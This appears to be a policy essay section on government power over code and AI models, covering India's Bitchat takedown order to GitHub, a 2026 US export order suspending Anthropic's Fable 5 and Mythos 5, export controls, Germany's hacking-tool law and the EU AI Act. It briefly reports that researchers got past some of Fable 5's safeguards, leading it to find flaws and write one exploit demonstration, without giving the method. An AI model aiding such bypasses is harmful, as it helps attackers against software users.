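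Another appeals court protected source code as speech in 2000, but courts can still restrict it. In 2001 a third court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for decrypting DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but allowed the order because it targeted what the program did when somebody ran it. A court would probably have to decide whether an order against a hacking agent did the same. American judges are more reluctant to ban publication in advance, though one did so for six months in the *Progressive* case.

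A court order can also affect people who have nothing to do with the dispute. For months, some developers in India could not reach the web address from which GitHub serves raw files, and applications that load code from it stopped working properly. The developers saw a message citing a court's instructions. TorrentFreak's *Site Blocking Fallout Keeps GitHub Unusable for Some Indians* suggests that a copyright order against pirate apps may have listed the whole address.

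### India's order against Bitchat

On 23 July 2026 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the home ministry, gave GitHub three hours to disable three repositories containing Bitchat, an open-source app that passes messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth. Student protesters in Delhi were using it because the government had repeatedly cut off mobile internet around their camp.

India's law for blocking online content, Section 69A of its Information Technology Act, provides for a hearing, written reasons and a review committee. Sinha (2026), in *BitChat-Github Takedown Shows India Redrawing Its Perimeter of Online Control*, explains that the agency instead used Section 79(3)(b), under which a host can lose its legal immunity for what users post if it ignores an official notice. The agency could therefore threaten GitHub with liability and leave the company to remove the code,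 rather than having to ban it directly.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian rights group whose statement The Wire (2026) published, argued that the order was illegal because Section 79(3)(b) doesn't grant a power to block content, the agency had identified no unlawful content, the laws it cited didn't fit a code host, and three hours near midnight left no time for legal advice. The first ground is contested. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) reports that the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to orders under the same clause.

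GitHub took nothing down. It considers a government request complete only if the request comes from a relevant agency and identifies both the illegal content and the law it breaks. GitHub then notifies the project's owners and lets them appeal. If it does block something, it tries to limit the block to the country concerned, and it publishes the request. GitHub was still waiting for a possible appeal when officials told technology companies orally on 24 July that they needn't comply, according to an unnamed executive in The Tech Trace's *Edition 28*. Nobody has explained the reversal.

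Compliance would have achieved little, because Bitchat had more than 3,000 public forks, according to The Defiant, and the app would have kept working on phones that already had it. The agency had also sent notices to Apple and Google. Removing Bitchat from their app stores would probably have kept it from more protesters than removing it from GitHub, since few people install apps from source code.

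The agency's reasoning could also apply to a hacking agent, although Bitchat doesn't break into anything. The agency objected to what the software made possible, including communication that the police couldn't intercept, rather than to any particular message. The case against publishing hacking agents also concerns what people could do with them. The harm from hacking agents is more direct and easier to document, but an official who can remove code for its capabilities can decide that being hard to monitor is a dangerous capability too.

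### The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

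Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass made the model usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass revealed only a few minor flaws.

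Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It also reported that, of the older and weaker models it tested, several found the same flaws and all could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but the claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government has published no comparable analysis.

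Commerce allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models. So the order may have led to a faster fix than negotiation would have, even if the original danger was small.

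Defenders lost both models for up to 19 days. Dozens of security experts asked the government in an open letter to restore access, arguing that the ban would slow people who were trying to find flaws before attackers did. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* illustrates this with Mozilla's repairs to Firefox and Cloudflare's use of Mythos to test how minor bugs in its own systems could combine into a serious attack. These examples show what such models can do for defenders, but nobody has counted how many repairs the shutdown delayed, and defenders could still use older models.

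Peter Swire, a former adviser to two US administrations, told the magazine that allies' banks need the best tools too, because attackers can enter American systems through a weaker partner abroad. He also thought the government had really wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. Commerce relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and on a rule meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person. In three earlier opinions, the department had also taken the view that remote use of software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user receives an answer,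 not the model's weights or source code. The government might reply that a rival can train an imitation on enough answers. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the order was legal.

These objections would help the firm much less. Sending source code to a foreigner is a standard example of an export, so Commerce could more easily require a licence for the firm's private transfers than for conversations with a hosted model.

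### Export controls and public code

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If the final list keeps the exemption,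 the controls should not apply to copies of ARTEX that are already online.

The United States has a similar exception for software that its maker has published widely. So does the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than 40 countries on exports of weapons and dual-use goods. These exceptions protect science and free speech, and spare governments from trying to control what everyone already has. But the firm might need a licence to send its planning method privately to three foreign security companies, and would not need one after making the method public on GitHub. The exceptions also give a firm that expects a restriction a reason to publish before it takes effect.

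Wassenaar controls have already caused problems for security research. In December 2013 Wassenaar's members agreed to control software for creating and operating "intrusion software", mainly because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. The wording also covered technical information that researchers exchange when they report a flaw. When the United States proposed rules to apply the agreement in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licences. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal risk.

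The American government dropped its proposal and asked for changes. In December 2017, four years after adopting the control, the members exempted information shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to an attack. The exemption should cover the firm when it reports an unpatched flaw to a foreign software maker, but probably not when it sends a complete agent to a foreign client.

### Germany's law on hacking tools

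Since August 2007 it has been a crime in Germany to make, obtain or distribute a program whose purpose is to commit certain computer offences. Parliament wanted to punish people who supply criminals, but security researchers couldn't tell whether the law covered their scanners and password crackers. Some took exploits offline or moved their projects abroad. To show how vague the law was, the computing site TecChannel reported the government's own security agency for linking to a password cracker, but prosecutors declined to investigate.

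In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear complaints from a security company's director, a university lecturer and a computer user, because the law didn't threaten their work. It held that the law covers a program only if its developer intended it for crime and that purpose shows in the program itself. Being suitable for crime isn't enough. An ordinary testing agent is legal under this reading. The law's main harm was two years of uncertainty for people who wanted to obey it. It is unclear how much criminals changed their behaviour.

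### Current rules on open release

In the United States, developers still decide whether to release their models openly. The government affirmed this in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which also encouraged open models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to let the government test their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that the order does not require a licence.

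The testing framework under that order exempts open-weight models, people familiar with it told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government might still review such a model if its abilities jumped. The exemption makes sense while open models are well behind, but it means officials check the models a company can still switch off and skip those it can't recall. The government had not published the framework by 13 October, according to Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so companies must also guess at the details.

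The European Union also permits open release but attaches more duties to powerful models. Its AI Act exempts providers of open models from some paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, even if the model is open. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall can stop a company from offering open weights but can't remove copies people have already downloaded. An agent code base usually contains no model, so most of these duties would fall on the company whose model the firm's agent calls.

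### Who should hold the power

Many people who think dangerous code should sometimes stay private still don't want a government to decide which code is dangerous. The Bitchat order supports their view, because officials used a law on unlawful content against a tool that protesters needed that week. The American case is more ambiguous. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities, and that the defence secretary celebrated the order amid an existing feud with Anthropic. Neither fact proves a political motive, but such a motive is hard to rule out when an order has no published standards.

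Just Security warns that the June order lets the National Security Agency designate models through a secret procedure, after which officials and developers could keep a model among "trusted partners" indefinitely. The restriction might then benefit a private group as much as the public. Kristian Stout broadly supports the order in International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, but fears that the review could favour established companies and give later administrations too much leverage. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress both conclude that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. The White House denies this, and an official quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said that release decisions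 "rest entirely with the companies".

But if they do, a few executives hold the power instead. Until this summer Anthropic and OpenAI chose which organisations got their strongest models, and nobody outside had a vote or a right of appeal. Commey expresses the difference between a company's interests and everyone else's in one line:

U = π − χJ

Here π is the company's profit from a release policy, J is the total harm, and χ is the share of the harm that the company itself bears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release earns the developer 5 units, gives everyone else 10 and causes 20 units of harm. If the developer bears a tenth of the harm, it gains 3 units overall and releases the code, although society loses 5. The same gap between the company's interests and society's can lead a company to withhold something useful because exclusive access is more profitable.

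Commey also considers the risk that controlled access can cause a large one-time loss if somebody breaks into the provider or takes political control of it. The baseline calculation sets that loss at zero. Anyone who fears a captured regulator should use a higher figure, which makes open release look better.

Private power is at least divided among companies. Someone whom Anthropic refuses can try OpenAI or an open-weight model, while a government can bind every company in its country at once. Governments answer to courts and elections, but that works only if people know what officials have ordered, and neither government published its order. The public learned of the Bitchat notice because Bitchat's developer posted it, and read the American letter because Bloomberg obtained it.

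Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a compromise in which the government could block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. For code, such a law could require officials to name the exact program, compare it with its substitutes, and publish their reasons unless that would reveal an attack. An emergency order could take effect at once but lapse after two weeks unless a court renewed it. To keep the June order in force under that rule, the government would have had to defend its evidence about Fable 5 before a judge by the 26th, the day it began making exceptions.
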